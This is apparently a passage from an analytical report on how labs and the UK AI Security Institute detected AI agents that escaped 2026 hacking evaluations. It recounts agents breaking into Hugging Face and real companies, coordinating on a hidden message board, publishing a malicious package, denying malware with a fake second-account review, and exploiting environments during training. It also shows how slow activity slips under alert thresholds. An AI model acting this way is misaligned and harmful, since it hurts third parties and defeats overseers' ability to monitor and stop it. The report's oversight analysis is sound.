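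Even a scope-aware monitor would have had little information about what was in scope in Anthropic's incidents, because the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access but did not state which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still clearly applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and may mislead the agent.

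Monitoring can also miss agents on systems that normally have controls. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) discusses a case from Anthropic's August risk report in which outdated instructions led an agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks disabled. The company's monitoring did not cover the sub-agents either, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the problem from the deletions. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

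### The criticism and the laboratories' answer

Security specialists were less surprised that agents escaped than that the laboratories could not see the escapes in real time. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani of the security company Horizon3.ai describes similar breakouts in 2019. A prototype agent on a colleague's home network logged in to a sound card's control page with a default password, then got through a misconfigured firewall and began scanning other systems. Antani and Evan Peña of the start-up Armadin recommend treating agents as potential insider threats, limiting their permissions and logging everything they do. Both work for companies that build security agents, but their advice is standard practice for human staff with privileged access.

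George Gerchow, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026), thought that OpenAI had the best containment in the industry, but called the week it took to identify its own agent "a dwell time failure". That figure comes from press accounts in July, which said the escape began on 9 July and OpenAI identified the agent on 16 July. OpenAI's later chronology gives a gap of 12 days, from 8 July, when agents reached the internet, to 20 July, when the company found evidence of its involvement.

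The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that the gap was not in detection. It calls for fixed checkpoints, unaffected by a model's arguments, that allow, block or escalate each action before it runs. The record partly supports both views. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents moving through the internal network on 27 June and let the run continue, so better detection alone would not have helped at that point. But they did not see the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and a fixed checkpoint can block only the routes its designers thought of.

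The laboratories have largely accepted the criticism. Anthropic said in July that real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also maintains that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

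That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it about a case whose details it already knew. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, so the rule that staff should pause a run whenever they cannot rule out a real problem may matter more than the monitor. In June, on-call staff could let a run continue without first showing that it was safe. The new rule depends on somebody answering the page, and in August OpenAI was still building the tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

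## Alerts from network and system activity, and the delay before anyone acts

OpenAI did not monitor its hacking evaluations live in the summer of 2026, but its security tools flagged unusual activity on its network and accounts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert and repaired a server on 5 July. They ended the evaluation only after the 19 July alert, almost six days after its agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face. For nearly all of the time between the agents' first escape and that alert, someone at OpenAI had already seen a sign of trouble.

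### How records of activity become an alert

Anomaly alerts use records that computer systems produce in normal operation. Network records show which machine contacted which, when, and how much data passed between them. Identity records cover logins, requests for access and the permissions each account used. Control records list changes to the infrastructure, such as a new account or a new virtual machine. After the incident, OpenAI began setting up a common monitoring standard for all three kinds of record across its research environments.

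The simplest alert is a fixed rule. In a port sweep, one machine tries many network entry points in quick succession, so a tool can raise an alert whenever a machine contacts more than a set number within a minute. Other activity is suspicious only in unusual amounts, and the tool then needs a baseline, meaning a measure of what is normal for that account or machine. A common method turns each new count x into a score:

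z = (x − μ)/σ

Here μ is the average count and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies. The tool raises an alert when z passes a threshold.

Suppose an account makes an average of 40 requests for access an hour, with a standard deviation of 6, and the tool raises an alert when the count is more than 4 standard deviations above the average, which is 64 requests. If the counts follow a normal distribution, a harmless hour exceeds 64 requests about three times in 100,000. A company that checks 1,000 such accounts every hour would get about five false alarms a week. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, it would get more than 30 a day. Real activity comes in bursts, so the actual number of false alarms would probably be higher.

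A high threshold keeps false alarms manageable but misses slow activity. An agent that makes 100 extra requests in one hour sets off the alert at once. If it spreads them over 20 hours, the hourly average rises only from 40 to 45, and the chance that at least one of those hours exceeds the threshold is under 2 per cent.

A baseline of normal activity can also include the misbehaviour it is meant to reveal. OpenAI's agents wrote their first unauthorised file to the company's software server on 20 April and were leaving messages there by 12 May. A tool that built its baseline for that server in June would have counted some of the agents' traffic as normal.

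Tripwires work without a baseline. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password or an unused server. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, so false alarms are rare and any use is suspicious, even by an agent that works slowly. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems. They would work well against agents like the ones in this incident, which collected credentials wherever they found them and tested them. But a tripwire detects only an agent that touches it, and a company can place tripwires only on systems it controls.

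### Why an alert rarely explains itself

An anomaly alert shows that something changed, but usually not why. A port sweep looks much the same whether it comes from an engineer taking an inventory, an agent attacking its assigned practice machine, or an agent looking for a way out of its environment. Responders have to work out which it is, and in a hacking evaluation an innocent explanation is always available.

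The agents' written reasoning would often have shown whether the activity was misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." In the network records, the same action could appear as a request, made with a valid credential, to a website that AI researchers use every day.

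Legitimate access also made the activity harder to spot. The software server supplied agents with software packages and was allowed to contact the internet to do so. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for the server, and the agents used that login to build their message board, without exploiting any flaw. It was therefore hard to tell from the records which agent had used the shared account, or whether the use was proper.

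Hugging Face had a similar difficulty. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's own report by the IT company noze, the agents sent their commands through public services such as text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. An alarm that looks for connections to disreputable websites would not have gone off.

Anomaly alerts have an advantage over monitors that read transcripts, because an agent's explanations cannot sway them. A victim can also use them without access to the agent's transcript. But they depend on sensors that an intruder may be able to reach. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's own security-monitoring tool.

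### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

At 18:24 UTC on 26 May, agents used a flaw in the software server to reach the internet. Within days of the escape, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest signal OpenAI has described, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know what the team had seen.

Agents gained administrator rights on the server at 20:15 on 26 June and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. The port-sweep alert came the next day, and on-call staff let the run continue. Agents first ran their own code on the server at 04:55 on 29 June, less than two days after the alert.

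The compromise came to light only after the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring the server, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken control, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator rights and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July.

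The repair held for less than two days. By 12:56 on 6 July, the rebuilt server had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents were back on the internet. That afternoon they set up a new message board of a kind that the repairs did not prevent.

The agents' training may partly explain how quickly they recovered. OpenAI had trained the model responsible for most of the intrusion while the first message board and the route to the internet were still open. It later reviewed past runs and found that agents had increasingly shared data with one another during that training. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but did not undo what the model had learned. A delay in recognising misbehaviour during training can therefore cause damage that remains after engineers fix the original vulnerability.

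On 9 July the agents took control of a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base. The next day they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. On 11 July they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems and ran their first command there. Within 13 hours of running code on a single machine, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had copied four private code repositories and stolen a signing key that let them create administrator credentials for OpenAI's software server. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two outside research groups counted about 700 agents in the attack.

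OpenAI's chronology contains no alert between 5 and 19 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. Agents set it off when they turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, this alert would not have occurred, and the company might have learned of its role only from the victim.

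Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that delay, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43. At 15:59 they took control of the physical or virtual machine that hosted their container, the compartment in which the server software ran. At 17:34 one agent solved its assigned hacking exercise.

If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for chain-of-thought alerts had applied to this alert, and somebody had responded at once, the pause would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

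| Interval | Length | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access (26 May, 18:24) to port-sweep alert (27 June) | About 32 days | Shared methods for getting out, and administrator rights on the software server |
| Port-sweep alert to security incident (5 July, 19:50) | About 8 days | The ability to run their own code on the server |
| Security incident to renewed internet access (8 July, 00:06) | 2 days 4 hours | Another way out, after losing their earlier access |
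| Renewed internet access to decisive alert (19 July, 12:03) | 11 days 12 hours | Control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, private code and data, and a signing key for OpenAI's server |
| Decisive alert to first stopped runs (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes | 956 secrets and administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster |

### Hugging Face detected the intrusion first

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, although it had none of the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and that a combination of signals exposed the attack. The security team cut the agents' network access before the agents' last recorded action, at 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion less than two and a half days after the agents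 extracted the first production secrets.

This was fast for network defence, where even victims who find the intruder themselves take a median of 9 days, according to Mandiant's data. But it was too slow to keep the agents out of the company's clusters, which they took over within hours.

Hugging Face could probably have reacted sooner with the signals it had. According to noze, several of its security systems detected something during the attack, but nobody connected the signals in time and the alerts had too low a priority. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

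The day of the week may have mattered at both companies. The agents took over Hugging Face's clusters on a Saturday and Sunday, and OpenAI's three alerts also came on weekends, one during the Independence Day holiday. Neither company blames staffing, and three alerts are too few to establish a pattern. But an on-call team with fewer specialists to consult is more likely to accept the first plausible explanation.

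Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems but not who was responsible, and its announcement said that the model behind the attack was still unknown. It found out on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's software server. The connection became clear once the two companies compared their evidence.

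Delays calculated by combining the two companies' records may be wrong by several hours. Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands with full control of the program on Modal from 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first confirmed access of that kind to 11:34. If both entries describe the same step, the records differ by more than seven hours. That difference hardly affects a delay of eleven days, but it would make a calculated delay of a few hours meaningless.

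### Where the time went

OpenAI found evidence of what the agents had done to Hugging Face on 20 July, about 54 days after they first gained internet access on 26 May. The internal team was the first at OpenAI to notice something wrong, before the end of May, so at least 49 of those days, about 90 per cent, passed after that.

Different people knew different parts of what had happened. The team in late May had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board and the route into the network. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had administrator control of the server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response at that time were not aware of the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier, or of the significance of the agents' communication.

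With all three pieces, those leaders could have seen that the agents were sharing ways to escape. They saw only a compromised server, so they fixed it and let the evaluations resume. That was a reasonable response to an ordinary security problem, but the agents had the motive and the ability to look for another flaw, and they found one within about a day of the restart.

Signals can easily get lost before anyone acts on them. Suppose somebody has to see a signal, understand it and pass it to a person with authority, who has to decide to intervene. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the signal leads to action about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Two such signals would both fail about 35 per cent of the time if they were independent. In practice the failures are linked, because anyone who knows that the agents are supposed to be hacking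 can explain away each new signal in the same way.

Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. This criticism fits the period from 8 to 19 July, when agents attacked another company for days without setting off any alert that OpenAI has reported. It fits June less well, because the tool worked then and on-call staff understood much of what they found. Better monitoring in July would have shortened the intrusion, but a different decision in June might have prevented it.

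OpenAI has conceded much of this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post of the same day, 26 August, says that they "should have", and names weak escalation of early warnings as a cause of the incident. The stronger wording seems justified for the decision of 27 June, because responders knew by then that agents were using a shared server to move through the network, and stopping one evaluation would have caused little disruption.

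The June alert looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI has not said how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, and a port sweep linked to a hacking test might not have stood out if there were hundreds.

IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes a recent exercise in which testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, used the same methods against two infrastructure organisations at the same time. One security team caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other organisation, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The testers read that security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. Despite the first team's quick response, the testers eventually took over the main Windows network at both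 organisations.

OpenAI's planned changes to its incident response address the part of the delay caused by people. It is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The rules will also say which teams must take part and who may stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI says it is making these changes because misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The events of June and July support this explanation, because security staff thought they had a server problem when specialists in AI behaviour might have recognised a problem with the model.

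Such rules would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, when on-call staff already had the relevant facts. They would have done less between 8 and 19 July, because escalation rules have no effect until somebody has a signal to escalate.

### Reporting deadlines start at discovery

California and the European Union both require AI developers to report serious incidents, but the deadlines start only when the company knows about the incident, so they put no pressure on it to detect incidents quickly.

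California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadline for these reports at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

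The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much it matters which date a reporting deadline runs from. OpenAI became aware on 20 July, so if the rules applied, its report would have been due by 25 July under the EU code and by 4 August in California. The company announced its involvement on 21 July. If the deadlines had run from 11 July, when agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, the EU deadline would have expired on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Counted from the incident itself, both deadlines for Anthropic's January case would have passed months before the company found it in August.

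It is unclear whether the rules covered this intrusion. California's definition mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The main doubt under EU law is whether it covers the unreleased research model that led the attack, since the Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the market.

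It makes sense for reporting deadlines to run from discovery, because a company cannot report an incident it does not know about. A deadline that ran from the incident itself could also discourage audits, since a developer that found a seven-month-old break-in in its old transcripts would have proved that it had already missed the deadline. The present rules avoid this problem, but they set no deadline for a developer that never searches.

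The legal deadline also depends on what counts as "discovering" or "becoming aware" of an incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using a shared server to move through the network, but not that the agents had administrator rights on it. If a company counts as discovering an incident only when its leaders understand what the facts mean, slow escalation delays both the response and the legal deadline. The EU code is somewhat stricter, because its duty also applies when the company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

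Other provisions cover detection but set no time limit. Large developers in California must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the EU code calls for its signatories to have suitable methods for finding serious ones. A company could satisfy both with a process that takes months. Investigators may look more closely after an incident. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion, and other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

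Regulators could already measure how long detection takes, because incident reports in California and under the EU code are meant to include the date and a description of the incident. If regulators also asked when the first alert or staff observation occurred, they could distinguish a developer that had no warning from one that was warned and let the run continue.

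## Searching old transcripts for misbehaviour

A retrospective audit can uncover misbehaviour that set off no alert, if the transcripts still exist and somebody decides to search them. Anthropic's review in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case. Within a day of starting, the company found three break-ins that had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. It missed a fourth, the oldest, because its search left out the transcript that recorded it.

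### How Anthropic searched

Anthropic began checking its cybersecurity evaluations on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company was looking for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Staff found transcripts of possible cases that same day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By 24 July Anthropic had identified three incidents in six runs.

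That search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. To disclose the incidents quickly, the company had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent does the searching, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had an internet connection. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the incidents. When they scanned the missed transcripts, they found the fourth incident, from January.

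The gap was in coverage, the share of agent activity that anyone checks. Even a perfect scanner would have missed the January incident because nobody gave it the transcript. The gap came to light when Anthropic had to prepare its records for an outsider. While someone looking for examples can stop after finding a few, an investigator needs the complete set, so somebody has to work out what it includes.

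Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and others from training environments, sub-agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, which was far cheaper than reviewing all 481 million. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

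The result is good evidence against a large number of similar break-ins, but weaker evidence that there were none. The scan found all four known incidents, but four cases are too few to measure its recall (the share of bad episodes it flags) with much precision. A scan with an 80 per cent chance of catching each incident would find all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), and one with a 50 per cent chance would do so about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic designed the scan after studying at least three of the incidents, so it probably works best on similar cases. Its first stage looked for internet access, so it could have missed an agent that damaged internal systems without going online.

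### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by a partner company, Irregular. A configuration mistake had left an internet connection open in those tasks.

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the machine a network address that conflicted with another's. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried seven more times during the run. It eventually reached a third party's machine and found a password in a file there. With administrator access, it collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information.

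In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the practice target before it found the company's website. It then downloaded users' email addresses, deleted an account and retrieved chat histories. It also came across accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

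Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It took more than 1,300 actions to get an account, during which it tried and failed to obtain money for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new software. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

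An internal research model's target, a practice machine, shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses for another target and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

No person at Anthropic intervened in any of these runs. The January run ended when the model used up its token budget, and the Mythos 5 session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. The Opus 4.7 run ended when the company's server stopped responding. PyPI's automated security removed the Mythos 5 package in less than an hour, long before Anthropic knew that its model had published it.

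### How long the incidents went unnoticed

Anthropic has given months for some incidents but no exact days, so how long they went unnoticed can be calculated only as a range. The research model's run is dated to June 2026 because that month appears in its chain of thought. Casar (2026), a US congressman who has pressed the company for details, also calls it "the June incident".

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Detection latency |
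|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 182 to 242 days |
| Earliest of those found in July | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days |
| Internal research model | June | 24 July | 24 to 53 days |

The longest run took roughly 34 hours. The shortest possible latency in the table, 24 days, is about 17 times as long, and the January incident went unnoticed for at least 128 times as long as that run. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also dates the discovery of the January incident to August.

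Earlier discovery could have protected the later victims. The January model reached the internet by the same route the research model used in June. If somebody had read the January transcript within a week, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed that route months before the June break-in, and might also have checked the rest of the environment.

In the January run, the model also tried eight times to abandon the task and could not, a sign of a broken test that someone could recognise without understanding hacking. A routine search for failed attempts to quit could have led someone to this transcript, and then to the break-in.

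Anthropic acted quickly once it had found the first three incidents. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after the discovery, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so they could not have alerted Anthropic sooner. Anthropic took longer to disclose the January incident, which it made public on 9 September, between 9 and 39 days after finding it.

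The audit probably also helped uncover an incident at another developer. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from the faulty environment. In a post on outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) describes a case much like that of Opus 4.7. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website and used credentials it found to operate it.

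### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate of misbehaviour

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and it is tempting to read this as the frequency with which Claude attacks strangers. But a model can break into an outside company only if it has a way to reach one, so the figure combines two probabilities:

P(break-in) = P(open connection) × P(break-in | open connection)

Only the last term describes the model's behaviour. The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic's published accounts do not establish how many of them actually had it. The share of runs with access that led to a break-in would be one in a hundred if 600 had it, but one in ten thousand if 60,000 did. Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the total covers.

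The six runs are also not independent. Four were attempts at the same task, in which a coincidence of names led the model to the same company each time. Giving the fictional target a different name would probably have reduced the count from six to two, with no change in the model.

The incident count leaves out less serious misbehaviour. In August, Anthropic ran monitors over recent internal evaluations and found that models had exploited various faults in how their sandboxes were configured. These cases were not counted because none of them compromised an outside system.

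The ratio means little because it depends so heavily on how many transcripts are searched. After the wider search, there were seven known runs in 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the original ratio, even though Anthropic had found another break-in.

Experiments give a better idea of what models do when the conditions for misbehaviour are present. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. These percentages probably overstate the danger in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models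 were also right whenever they concluded that the environment was fake. Still, the results show that an audit can find very few cases of misbehaviour even when the risk is high in particular circumstances.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. On this reading, Claude had acted reasonably on false information people gave it about its environment. The main evidence was Claude's chain of thought, in which it regularly called the real internet a simulation.

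By 31 August Anthropic was also pointing to two problems in the models themselves, and on 9 September it withdrew the original interpretation. Its researchers now think the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which they call biased reasoning, and were reckless in pursuit of their task. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

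Two experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript did the most to change how it was interpreted. In one, researchers showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such a sign in only three cases, about 1 per cent. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so during the task.

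In the other, researchers edited the evidence the model saw and restarted the run from chosen points. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

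The July interpretation is still partly right. Mythos 5 usually stopped when the facts were beyond doubt, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred in a properly sealed environment. But the July account described the false belief as something people had given the model, whereas the experiments suggest that the model did much to maintain that belief.

The other two incidents also look different after closer study. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent, had stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to become more likely than not to have stopped. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are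 independent, and if they are not, the model might never stop.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as real but assumed that it had permission. When researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the model interacted with the site in 23 per cent of replays, down from 69 per cent. A direct note from the operator reduced this to zero.

Anthropic found the three July incidents in one day, but took another 47 days to publish the revised explanation. By then it had still not studied the January incident in the same depth. METR's investigation was to run for at least eight more weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. Anthropic has permitted the employees to share confidential information.

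How long it takes to understand misbehaviour matters because the explanation determines the remedy. A company that saw only an operational failure would close the connection and correct the prompt. The deeper investigation also led Anthropic back to a decision about how it trained Mythos 5. It had trained one version of the model with a few exercises meant to teach appropriate limits and another without them. It released the version without them, mainly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

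### OpenAI's review of its training records

OpenAI, by contrast, already knew about the intrusion at Hugging Face and was trying to find out where the behaviour had come from. It reviewed the models' chains of thought, actions and final outputs in millions of past training and evaluation runs.

The results show that a total count of misbehaviour can hide a rise in serious cases. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

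OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during training. One agent had to publish a post with a specified update time on a practice social-media site, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly. Training rewarded it for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely.

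Trends of this kind are more informative than a simple count, because a detector can miss many cases and still show the right direction. If it catches 40 per cent of cases throughout, and the true number triples from 10 to 30 per 10,000 runs, the recorded number also triples, from 4 to 12. The comparison fails if recall changes over the period, which is a possible problem here because OpenAI had improved its monitor's recall using what it learned from the Hugging Face incident. A monitor tuned to behaviour from July may recognise later forms of a habit better than earlier ones, and so exaggerate the increase.

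One of OpenAI's findings suggests which transcripts to read first. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking evaluation. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. A developer usually knows which tasks its models have never solved, so it could start with those transcripts without guessing what form the misbehaviour will take. Blocked tasks also played a part in the January and June incidents at Anthropic, where both models had lost their assigned target.

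### How the UK's AI Security Institute noticed its own case

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, discovered an incident of its own within days. It had set agents a hacking exercise in simulated networks, with 122 runs across seven models. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The team soon found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

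After an alert flagged one run, staff spent the next hours and days searching the transcripts of all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading. They found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, all between 25 and 28 July, in 10 runs, including the one already flagged. The longest delay before detection was therefore about three and a half days, compared with months at Anthropic.

The alert was partly luck, because the agent had turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub and general security monitoring happened to cover Tor traffic. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, which AISI had deliberately left open, the team might have learned of the attack from its victims.

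A member of the public recognised the attack while it was happening. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a timeline of the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours. The outsider tested the proposed code in a protected environment and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to post what looked like an independent review in its favour. The outsider had no way of knowing who was running the agent or whom to alert.

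The Institute found unsanctioned actions in 8 per cent of runs, almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006, but the two rates are not directly comparable. All the Institute's agents had internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The Institute also counted lesser actions, such as registering accounts with outside services. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents in this set-up attacked real targets.

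The Institute's figures allow a rough comparison between models, because all of them faced similar conditions. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

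Telling the developers took longer than stopping the agents. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before AISI made it public. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

### Would Anthropic have found the incidents by itself?

Anthropic replied on 24 August to a list of questions about the incidents. On 2 September, Casar wrote back that the answers were insufficient and that nothing in them suggested the company's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". At the time, the longest known delay was about three months. Anthropic made the January incident public a week later.

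The company's usual practice of reviewing only a sample of its evaluation transcripts supports him. If a team reviews a random share f of all runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of k bad runs is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

A 10 per cent sample has about a 34 per cent chance of including at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs, and only a 10 per cent chance of including an incident confined to a single run, such as the one in January. The reviewer would also have to recognise the attack. Anthropic has not published the size of its sample, but any small sample will miss most rare events. A transcript left out of the sample stays unread until somebody decides to go back to it.

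Anthropic has said that, besides real-time monitoring, it would have helped if it and Irregular had checked every path to the internet before the evaluations began and reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Checking the internet paths would have been the most valuable, because it could have prevented the incidents altogether. Reviewing network records might have been the easiest way to catch them, since any outside connection from a supposedly sealed environment is suspicious.

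Casar's question about network logs is particularly useful. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, whether they had collected network logs at all, and whose job it was to read them. The companies lacked a basic safeguard if nobody kept such logs, and if the logs existed but nobody read them, the problem was the same as with the transcripts.

Anthropic has called its search a "proactive review", which is fair in that no victim had complained, but OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. OpenAI had discovered its own role only after its agents set off an alert on 19 July. Without that alert, Anthropic would probably still have found the incidents before long through another outside prompt, because AISI's case came to light independently on 28 July and mainly involved an Anthropic model.

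## What it costs to review transcripts in bulk

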